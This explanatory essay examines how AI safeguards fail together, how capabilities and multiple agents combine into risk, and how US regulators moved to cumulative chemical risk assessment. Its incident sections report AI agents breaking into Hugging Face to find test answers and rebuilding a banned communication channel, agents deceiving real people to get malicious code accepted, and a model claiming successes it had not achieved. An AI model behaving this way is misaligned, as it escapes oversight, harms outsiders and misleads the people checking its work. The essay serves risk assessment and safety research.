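Developers rarely rely on one protection. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious accounts. In the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, each protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025) describe the two extremes in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten protections each fail with probability 0.1, independently, the chance that all of them fail is 10⁻¹⁰. If they always fail together, the chance is 0.1, the same as with a single protection.

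Real safeguards presumably fall somewhere in between. For two safeguards that each fail with probability *p*, and whose failures have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both fail is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.1, this gives:

| Correlation | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The last column implies that as correlation rises, staff see fewer incidents in which one safeguard fails and the other holds. The system may therefore look more reliable from day to day even as both safeguards become more likely to fail together.

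Safety engineers distinguish two forms of this problem, which can overlap. In a common-mode failure, as McDermid and colleagues define it, systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. In a common-cause failure, one event, such as a flood or loss of cooling, disables several systems at roughly the same time. Even a rare common cause can account for most of the risk of total failure. If ten safeguards fail independently, each with probability 0.1, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. Adding a 1% chance of an event that disables all ten raises the chance of total failure to about 1%, a hundred million times higher. An eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

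*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how hazards could combine when generative models from the same source write, defend and test a program. The models may share blind spots, so the first could introduce a flaw that the second misses and the third never checks for. Favourable verdicts from all three would then provide little more assurance than a verdict from one.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of a single widely used model from correlated failures of several models. In the first case, a biased language model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once. In the second, models from separate suppliers could fail together if they have similar training data or designs, so buying from different companies helps only if the models really differ.

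Estimates of how much today's safeguards share the same weaknesses still rest largely on judgement. Dung and Mai compared seven AI alignment techniques across seven failure modes and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them, with notable variation between techniques. Their analysis is theoretical and does not measure failure rates, but it supports choosing a less reliable safeguard with different weaknesses over a more reliable one that duplicates an existing safeguard. If an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding an independent one that fails 20% of the time cuts the joint failure rate to 2%, whereas adding a perfect duplicate leaves it at 10%.

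Evaluations split by domain can miss a shared weakness because each team tests the safeguards only against its own kind of misuse. The biological and cyber protections, for example, may rest on the same refusal training. A trick that defeats that training would defeat both, so a developer would be wrong to treat their low probabilities of failure as independent.

### Several models or tools at once

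Capability evaluations usually examine one developer's model, but an attacker can use several. Suppose a plan has two independent steps. With model A, an attacker has an 80% chance of completing the first step and a 10% chance of completing the second, and with model B these chances are reversed. An attacker who uses only one of the models has an 8% chance of completing the plan, so each model would pass a test that allows up to a 10% chance of success. An attacker who uses the better model for each step has a 64% chance. Adding model B would not help if model A also gave an 80% chance of completing the second step.

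*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) gave this idea experimental support. It reported that weak models paired with a frontier model succeeded more often than either did alone. The second component could also be a specialised scientific program that supplies a calculation the language model gets wrong.

Some developers test their models with the tools that users are likely to have, but they can't test with tools that don't exist yet. If model B comes out six months after model A, the danger from model A rises that day, even though its developer has changed nothing and every result in its safety report is still correct.

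Models can also create a danger together when no one is trying to misuse them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines risks that arise when AI agents interact and that cannot be deduced from the behaviour of a single agent. In one scenario, AI agents trade power on a smart electricity grid. If many of them respond to the same price signal in the same way, this herding can make the market volatile. Each agent may be doing what its owner wants, buying when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive, so a test of one agent in an otherwise normal market would find sensible behaviour.

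*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that in compound AI systems, individually safe agents can produce unsafe behaviour as a group. Responsibility is also harder to trace, because different companies may supply the parts. There is no settled way to predict group behaviour from tests of single models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the question as unresolved, particularly where many agents interact and effects emerge "beyond the model level".

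### Modest harms that accumulate

Suppose a public agency can investigate 100 incidents a week, and it starts to receive 30 cases a week of each of four kinds of AI-related incident. It could handle any one kind alone, but together they bring 120 cases a week, so the backlog grows by 20 each week. After ten weeks, 200 cases are waiting, and each new one has to wait two weeks. Looking only at the largest ratio of demand to capacity, 0.3, would miss this overload. The right measure here is the sum of the ratios, 1.2, because all four kinds of incident use the same resource.

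The backlog can then make the incidents worse, since a fraud that investigators could have stopped on Monday runs for two more weeks. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar pattern on a larger scale, in which disturbances that would be manageable alone coincide, reinforce one another and weaken the capacity to respond. They do not claim this is more likely than a single large disaster.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, extends the argument to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Most discussion of such risks from AI assumes what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, that the catastrophe would be an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system with the wrong goal. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until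 some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Whereas a decisive catastrophe has one source whose effects spread everywhere, an accumulative one has many sources, each of which damages some parts of society and makes the damage from the next harder to repair.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. By then AI has enabled mass manipulation, insecure household devices, pervasive surveillance, economic upheaval and routine violations of rights. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information do not cooperate. Governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

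The scenario is not a clear example of small harms adding up, because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster in any society, and a good cyber threshold should already cover it. But the earlier harms would make the blackout more damaging. A cybersecurity team that assumed working markets and trusted authorities would therefore underestimate the damage, even if it judged the model's hacking ability perfectly.

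Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as an example of how a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but much of the world's economy and daily life recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. The argument that accumulated harms could cause a catastrophe is therefore stronger than the argument that they could cause extinction, and Kasirzadeh allows for this more modest claim.

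Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects, which would make the hypothesis useless for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. This is a reasonable research programme, but it lacks critical thresholds for how much accumulated damage is too much, which Kasirzadeh leaves to other work.

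Accumulation can also happen inside one AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes long-running agents that make many small changes until the system is no longer the one that was assessed. Comparing the current system with the original would reveal a problem that checking each change against the previous version would miss.

Kasirzadeh uses the term "risk fragmentation problem" for the gaps left when separate groups study social, catastrophic and existential harms. Frontier safety frameworks contribute to those gaps by design, since they mostly cover dangers that are severe and either arrive quickly or cannot be undone. None of the four kinds of incident at the overloaded agency would meet those criteria.

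## What evidence is there that AI capabilities combine in practice?

The plot against the water company and its probabilities are fictional, but since mid-2025 developers, governments and researchers have described real AI systems that used several capabilities together. Much of this evidence is weaker than it first appears, because it shows that two capabilities were present but not what difference having both made.

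### Co-occurrence and interaction

Capabilities co-occur when an AI system uses more than one of them in the same episode. They interact when having both produces a different result from the one their separate effects predict. Demonstrating an interaction requires measuring the outcome with neither capability, with each one alone, and with both. In the two-step version of the water-company plot, the chance of success was 1% with neither, 3% with either one alone, and 9% with both. Someone investigating a real attack would see only the case with both. They might learn from the logs that the model had helped with both steps, but not whether blocking one kind of help would have cut the chance of success to 3% or hardly changed it.

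The prediction also depends on the rule used to combine the two separate gains. Adding them predicts 5%, so the actual 9% looks like a strong interaction, but multiplying them predicts exactly 9%, which leaves no interaction to explain. A claim that two capabilities "multiply" risk is therefore not very informative without the measurements and the rule.

A real attack that combines capabilities from several domains is still useful evidence, even if nobody can say how much each capability contributed. One defence of separate thresholds assumes that no plausible attack draws on several capabilities that each fall just short of their threshold. A single attack that combines domains counts against that assumption.

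### Crimes carried out with AI agents

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data and extort money. The Japan Times (2025) reported at least 17 victims, including health-care organisations, emergency services and government bodies, and ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000. Claude analysed the stolen financial data to set the ransoms and produced the notes that appeared on victims' screens, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). The plan drew on skills from several domains, combining hacking with financial analysis and intimidation.

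A cybersecurity test that covered a whole break-in would probably have flagged the hacking. It would have missed the financial analysis, which is ordinary office work and not a threat domain in any of the major frameworks. If that analysis improved the attackers' demands enough to double the average payment, the expected loss from each break-in would also double, but the model's cyber score would stay the same.

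Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the case. According to OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who heads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that one person could now do what might otherwise have taken a team of sophisticated attackers. This claim about what the combination adds rests on Klein's judgement, because Anthropic could observe what its model did but not what the criminal would have managed without it.

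Three months later, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work against roughly thirty organisations, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. A small number of the attacks succeeded. The campaign combined hacking with autonomy, an ability that strengthens others. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed successes it had not achieved, so people had to check its work. A test of single intrusions would not measure this drawback or how many targets a few operators could pursue at once.

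### Tests that spilled into the real world

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure their full ability. It attributed the intrusion to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype (OpenAI, 2026). The incident involved cyberattack, misalignment and cooperation between agents, the last of which most frameworks do not treat as a domain.

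In its technical report, OpenAI blames the break-in on a "confluence" of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages between agents that were supposed to be working separately. According to the report, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and this 22% made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents also joined the discussions more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. This is better evidence than most incident reports contain, but hard tasks may differ from easy ones in other ways, and the figures don't show whether the break-in would have happened without one of the three factors.

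OpenAI later ran something closer to an experiment. It measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during the same test. In preliminary results, the rate fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of a commercial product. The model's underlying skill presumably hadn't changed, so a hacking score would be a poor guide to this risk.

The comparison also illustrates how safeguards can fail together. The models ran without OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards, its product instructions or the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI left out all three for the same reason, to measure the models' maximum ability.

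A test in a single domain could have missed the danger. A cyber test could show that the models were able to break into a company, but not that they would do so to cheat. A misalignment test on models with weak hacking skills might have found plenty of cheating but no serious consequences. The warnings that did appear also crossed a boundary between teams. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, the agents had already caused an outage. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed work, and within days the agents had rebuilt their channel of communication. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit its categories of safety or security incident, and it is setting up a joint procedure for responding.

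The CSIS essay describes the incident as an early example of capability and loss of control "multiplying risk". A good argument for this is that both seem to have been necessary, just as a product is zero if either factor is zero. The model would have failed to get out of the test without enough skill, and it would have stayed inside if it had respected its limits. But nobody has measured the size of the effect.

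A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

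Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online, so one agent's behaviour could make the next agent's more likely, which is a small example of models creating a danger together.

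The exercise combined hacking with deception, autonomy and cooperation between agents. AISI wrote that it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The UK government had said when it published the first trends report that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

A cyber test provoked the behaviour, but AISI learned of it only because its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the network. A manipulation test would probably have missed it too, because such tests measure how well a model persuades someone when told to. They don't show whether a model with a difficult hacking problem will start deceiving strangers.

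AISI cautions that it had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access, and that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. It also can't be sure when the agent understood that the people were real. But faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. The incident is strong evidence that the capabilities can occur together, but it gives little indication of how often they will in ordinary use.

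### General models with biological tools

Tests can supply some of the comparisons that incidents lack. In biology, the obvious combination to test is a general language model operating specialised scientific software. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* that most biosecurity assessments have examined the two separately. They gave 15 general models the computer-based task of redesigning a protein from a virus that infects people, using AI protein-design tools. They divided the task into eight steps, supplied the correct answers to earlier steps where necessary, and let each model attempt every step ten times. Seven models refused to take part.

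Gemini 3 Pro did best. It was perfect every time on four of the steps, and on the others its success rates were 30%, 30%, 50% and 60%. Its average across the eight steps was 71%, which sounds formidable. But the project needs all eight, and the product of the rates is only 2.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 had five rates of 90% or more and never got one of the other steps entirely right, so its product was zero. (Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%.)

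Those products assume a single attempt at each step. If a user could try every step ten times and recognise a perfect answer, Gemini 3 Pro's figures would imply a 94% chance of completing all eight. The combined danger therefore depends heavily on whether the user can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is difficult for a novice.

Cai and colleagues also recruited 11 experts to do part of the project with the same tools but no AI assistants. The experts averaged 0.55 out of 1 for planning, compared with 0.88 for each of the two best models. In choosing among finished designs, the experts averaged 0.70, while the two models scored 0.90 and 0.92. The experts matched or beat both models at running the design software. The study is good evidence of what models and tools can do together, but it doesn't measure an interaction between them, because it has no results for the models without the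 tools or for novices with the tools but no model.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tests a different combination, biology and programming. Its tasks include writing code for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. All eight models tested beat the median human expert. The experts averaged only 0.20 on the robot task, making both biological and programming mistakes even though all had experience in both fields. Two models got the robot task right in all ten attempts.

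The researchers then tried the task on a real robot, with a standard laboratory kit and an older model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A person passed error messages back to the model until its code ran. All three runs produced the intended DNA. Three runs are weak evidence of reliability, since code that worked only half the time would succeed in all three one time in eight. Still, the result shows that biology and programming skills can work together outside a simulation, which separate quizzes on each would not have shown.

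How the parts are connected also affects performance. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review, describes Paper2Agent, which packages a specialised genetics model as a set of tools, and reports that the packaged tools outperformed general agents. A new connector could therefore make an existing pair of models more capable.

### Groups of models compared with one

The clearest measured interactions come from experiments that vary how many copies of the same model work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

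No program could meet both goals. To catch 95% of the 28 cases among 100 test patients, a program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Each of the others cost $500, so the average was at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to know which goal the agents would sacrifice. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The researchers ran each combination of model and setup about 30 times. The table shows how many percentage points the team's average safety score was above or below the single agent's.

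| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer couldn't have predicted the team's behaviour from tests of a single agent or of a team on a different task.

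Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and notice harm, and less likely to fix the harm they noticed. On the sepsis task, the single agent's average advantage across the models fell from 24 percentage points to 4 when the researchers adjusted for these behaviours. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, and on the news task the adjustment narrowed the gap consistently for just one model.

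Srinivasan and colleagues' direct interventions are more convincing. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, but when the manager wrote a safety specification and made one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, most teams came close to the single agent's score. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and the harm comes from neglect rather than a dangerous skill. They also cite an earlier experiment in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents. Working in a team may therefore make models both better at attacking and less careful, and single-agent tests would not reveal either effect.

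*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an even cleaner experiment. Groups of nine agents had to spread their requests across services, and at most eight requests could succeed. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number as part of their input. In the other, they received different numbers. The researchers used the same numbers and prompts overall and changed only how they grouped them. Two of the models tested, Sol and Gemini, chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but their groups wasted markedly fewer requests when the agents received different numbers.

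If nine shoppers use the same coin toss to choose between two queues, they all end up in one queue, but if each tosses a separate coin, they spread out. Either way, each shopper joins the left-hand queue half the time, so watching one shopper would reveal nothing about the crowding. Two safeguards with a common weakness pose the same problem, which the researchers have measured here in isolation.

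In *Worse Together* (2026), agents also had trouble sharing resources. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents competed for a limited overnight computing budget. With eight or more researchers, these teams of agents did worse than a single agent that handled everyone's requests. Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value helped, except in the largest teams. These coordination failures occurred in harmless settings. They support the claim that groups can behave differently from their members, but they don't show that the result will be catastrophic.

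The most direct experiment on misuse is still the 2024 study that found an advantage in pairing weak models with a frontier model. The study tested each component separately and then together, a comparison the incidents lack.

### A trial in which the combination made little difference

The best evidence against large combined effects comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and switch between them freely. The tasks stood in for the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

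Four of the 77 people with the models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Because only nine people completed the tasks, the trial could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

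There were signs that the models helped with individual tasks and steps. In growing cells, 69% of the model users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the model users succeeded. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although their range of estimates included no effect. If gains of that size had multiplied across three independent tasks, completing all three would have been 2.7 times as likely, which is just above the top of the trial's range. This weakly suggests that modest gains at each step did not combine as the simple formula predicts.

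A more specific explanation is that molecular cloning, the copying and joining of DNA, may have been a bottleneck. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for cloning, so a novice who reached that step faster could still get stuck there. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

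AI models have helped novices much more with written and computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with several models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The study had no group limited to one model, so we can't tell whether using several made a difference. The CSIS essay cites another study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol. We would expect these large gains, alongside almost none in completed laboratory work, if that work requires physical skill that the model can't supply.

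### What later models have changed

The models in that trial are now well over a year old, and newer models have improved on some of their weaknesses. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) reported that changes proposed by GPT-5 made a cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. Cloning was a weak point in the novice trial, but making a procedure more efficient is different from teaching a beginner to carry it out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that a system called CRISPR-GPT has also guided junior researchers through successful gene-editing experiments, which suggests that the combination can work in a laboratory when the users have some training.

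Anthropic has tested newer models on written virology protocols. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the results, reports that people who used Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

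A September exercise with Mythos 5.1 came closer to testing whether a model can replace missing expertise. Anthropic paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Only two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher than the others, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best team without a plant disease specialist beat one of the teams with one on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

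The exercise had only five teams, all led by people with doctorates and working on paper, so it provides little evidence about novices. But it suggests that a model can now fill most of a gap between neighbouring specialities, so an evaluation that assumes attackers lack a particular kind of expert may be out of date. In separate tests by outside experts and company staff, Mythos 5.1 presented guesses as firm figures and was sometimes wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch the mistakes, while others carried them into the next step.

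## How did regulators move from single-chemical limits to cumulative assessment?

For most of the twentieth century, chemical regulators used separate limits for individual chemicals. They later moved to cumulative risk assessment, which estimates the joint risk from several chemicals or other stressors through all relevant routes of exposure. Some steps in this move took more than a decade, and laws and deadlines prompted more of it than new science did.

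### A safe level for one chemical

Toxicologists give groups of animals different daily doses of a chemical and look for the highest dose that causes no observable harm. Suppose rats stay healthy on 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day but develop liver damage on 30. Regulators divide the no-effect level of 10 by safety factors, usually 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The safe level is then 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 7 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult. For pesticides, US law now adds a further factor of 10 to protect children unless reliable data show that a smaller one is safe. With the full factor, the limit for a 15-kilogram child would be 0.15 milligrams a day.

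The tens are conventions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called them "rules of thumb" in its *Organophosphorus Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2006).

Most chemicals cause several kinds of harm, each at a different dose. As Monosson (2004) explains in *Chemical Mixtures*, regulators base the limit on the effect that appears at the lowest dose and assume that a dose too low to cause it won't cause the others either. That works for a single chemical, but not when several chemicals cause the same harm. A person who takes in four liver poisons, each at 95% of its limit, is in the same position as the AI model with four near misses.

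### Why laws and laboratories worked one substance at a time

Early US chemical laws dealt with particular products. In the early 1900s, the government chemist Harvey Wiley fed common food preservatives, including formaldehyde, to volunteers whom the press called the "poison squad". The results helped bring about the Food and Drug Act of 1906. Congress later passed separate laws for pesticides, air, surface water, drinking water and industrial chemicals. Under each law, regulators generally set limits for one substance at a time. A pesticide that reached people through both food and tap water could fall under two laws, and neither required anyone to add up the doses.

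Laboratories largely supplied the data that these laws called for. Monosson cites a review of 151 papers from 1992, which suggested that about 95% of the resources in toxicology went to studies of single chemicals. Toxicologists had known for decades that chemicals could act together. Chester Bliss had set out the main types of joint action in 1939, and pharmacologists routinely studied how drugs interact. But many regulators assumed that chemicals either did not interact at doses below their no-effect levels or did so too weakly to matter. Under that assumption, separate limits for each chemical were enough, and few people funded the experiments that could have disproved it.

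According to Sexton's *Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2012), when EPA and the Food and Drug Administration began formal risk assessments in the 1970s, they concentrated on how strongly individual manufactured chemicals caused cancer. National laws at the time also controlled pollution chemical by chemical, which suited an agency that had to defend each limit separately.

Factories were an early exception, since workers often breathed several solvents at once, at concentrations far higher than most people encountered elsewhere. This made the usual reassurance about low doses less convincing. In 1963, a professional body of industrial hygienists recommended adding together exposures to chemicals that damage the same organ, unless there was evidence against doing so. The federal government made this method legally binding in 1971, a year after Congress passed a workplace safety law.

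### Waste sites and the Red Book

EPA encountered the problem at abandoned waste dumps. In 1980, after chemical waste was discovered beneath the Love Canal neighbourhood in New York State, Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up such places. Regulators can set a limit for benzene without considering other chemicals, but to decide whether a family can live beside a dump, they have to consider everything in the ground. EPA's guidance for these sites acknowledged that several chemicals could cause harm together even if each was below its own threshold. The Coast Guard had a similar worry about inspectors who encountered many different cargoes in a working day, and in 1980 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined on its behalf how chemicals interact in the body.

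While EPA was working out what to do about the dumps, the Council published a more general report that shaped the field. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Assessors estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, and managers decide what to do about it given the law, the costs and the alternatives. Congress had asked for the study amid disputes over whether agencies were letting policy influence their science. According to EPA's *Guidelines for Cumulative Risk Assessment Planning and Problem Formulation* (2025), the Red Book led the agency to formalise its use of risk assessment to support regulation.

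The Red Book divided risk assessment into four stages that EPA still uses. Assessors establish whether a chemical can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose and how much of the chemical people encounter, then combine the answers to estimate the risk. This procedure helped greatly to make assessments consistent, but it starts with one chemical. It also left open the awkward question of whether an agency should regulate two pesticides together. Assessors can study whether the pesticides act on the body in the same way, but the decision is also one of policy and depends partly on the agency's legal powers.

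EPA issued its first guidelines for chemical mixtures in 1986 to support the Superfund programme. They ranked a study of the actual mixture as the best evidence, followed by a study of a similar mixture, and then by data on how pairs of the mixture's ingredients interact. Without any of these, the guidelines called for assessors to assume that the effects add up. For chemicals that act alike, assessors were to use dose addition, which treats the chemicals as dilutions of one another. For those that act differently, they were to use response addition, which combines the separate risks.

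The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) describes the guidelines as "relatively undetailed" and notes that assessors had good data on only some mixtures, such as diesel emissions. For other mixtures, they mostly added doses, using data from single-chemical studies. This method was meant as a last resort but became the normal one, so assessors still relied on the old data after the method changed. EPA later checked a sample of ten clean-up decisions and concluded that its staff had followed the guidance, but the sample was small and the agency was reviewing its own work.

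### Children's diets and a bargain over pesticides

The next push came from concern about children, who eat and drink more for their weight than adults do. In 1988 Congress asked the National Research Council to study the matter, and in 1993 the Council published *Pesticides in the Diets of Infants and Children*. The report recommended counting all of a child's exposure to pesticides, including exposure from air, dust, soil and pets as well as food.

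Meanwhile, a lawsuit had given pesticide manufacturers their own reason to want a new law. Since 1958, the Delaney Clause had forbidden food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, and it covered some pesticide residues in processed food. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that EPA could not make exceptions for residues with a negligible risk, which threatened many profitable products.

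The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 dealt with both problems. It exempted pesticides from the Delaney Clause and required "a reasonable certainty of no harm" instead. EPA had to add up a person's exposure to each pesticide from food, water and use around the home. It also had to consider the combined effects of pesticides with a common mechanism of toxicity, which EPA interprets as causing the same effect in the same organ through essentially the same sequence of biochemical events. Congress gave EPA until 3 August 2006 to review every existing limit on pesticide residues in food, beginning with the pesticides that seemed most dangerous.

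The science of mixtures had changed little in the three years since the Council's report, but EPA now had a duty to act and a deadline. In the same year, amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act required EPA to develop ways of studying mixtures in drinking water, which led to work on disinfection by-products.

### The organophosphate assessment

EPA started with the organophosphates, a family of insecticides that block acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need to switch off a signal. Without enough working enzyme, nerves keep firing. The organophosphates were an especially easy group to define because scientists already understood this mechanism well.

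The organophosphate assessment still took ten years. EPA's *Status of Cumulative Risk Assessment for Organophosphate Pesticides* (2002) lists some of the preparatory work, including a paper on the common mechanism in November 1998 and guidance on identifying groups that share a mechanism in February 1999. At the preliminary stage, in December 2001, EPA counted 39 organophosphates that inhibit the enzyme. A revised assessment followed in June 2002. The final update, dated 31 July 2006, three days before the deadline, covered more than 30 pesticides and ran to 522 pages, with further appendices in separate files.

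EPA converted the dose of each pesticide into an equivalent dose of methamidophos, which it chose as the reference because there was good data on exposure to it through swallowing, skin contact and breathing. To do this, it compared the doses that reduced the enzyme's activity in the brains of female rats by 10%. A milligram of a pesticide twice as potent as methamidophos counted as two milligrams of methamidophos. EPA also built the extra safety factor for children into each pesticide's potency. It kept the full factor of 10 for most of the group but reduced it for 10 of the 13 pesticides that had suitable data on young animals.

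Estimating exposure took at least as much work. For food, EPA combined government measurements of residues from 1994 to 2004 with a survey in which more than 20,000 people reported what they ate on two days. The measurements showed which organophosphates occurred in the same food sample, so EPA did not have to guess the combinations. For drinking water, it relied mainly on models of seven regions. It also considered eight pesticides with household uses, including lawn treatments, pet products and pest strips. EPA then used software to simulate people's exposure through a calendar year, averaging it over 21 days because the effect on the enzyme takes about three weeks to level off.

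EPA expressed the results as a margin of exposure, the dose that caused the 10% effect in rats divided by the dose that people receive. It wanted a margin of at least 100, to allow for the two usual factors of 10, and it looked mainly at the 99.9th percentile, where only one person in a thousand has a higher exposure. Two groups fell short. Children aged three to five had a margin of 99 nationwide, and children aged one to five in southern Florida had a margin of 61. (Another passage in the same summary puts the margin for the youngest Florida children near 80.)

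EPA dismissed the margin of 99 as no different from 100 in practice, which seems fair. It took the Florida result more seriously. The low margin there lasted for about 16 days a year and came almost entirely from one pesticide, phorate, draining from sugar cane fields into drinking water. EPA argued that its model exaggerated the exposure, partly by assuming that every grower sprayed on the same day. Laboratory tests also suggested that chlorination would destroy phorate within 24 hours. EPA concluded that the children were safe, and it required water monitoring to confirm this.

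These are good reasons to think the true exposure was lower, but they would have been stronger after the monitoring than before it. A decade of work had produced a single scale, a numerical target and a result that missed it, yet the decision still depended on how far EPA trusted its own model.

### What the assessment changed

Many uses of organophosphates ended between 1996 and 2006, including most household uses. In July 2005, the makers of dimethoate gave up its use on seven crops, including apples, grapes and spinach. Restrictions on dimethoate reduced the risk from food more than any other restrictions in the four years before the final update.

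It is harder to say how much of this came from assessing the pesticides together. EPA attributed the acceptable result largely to restrictions it had imposed after reviewing pesticides one at a time. On that reading, the joint assessment mainly confirmed that those restrictions were enough. But EPA did those reviews under the same Act, while it was preparing the joint assessment, and it singled out some of the largest contributors to the combined risk. Nobody can observe what EPA would have done if it had only reviewed pesticides individually.

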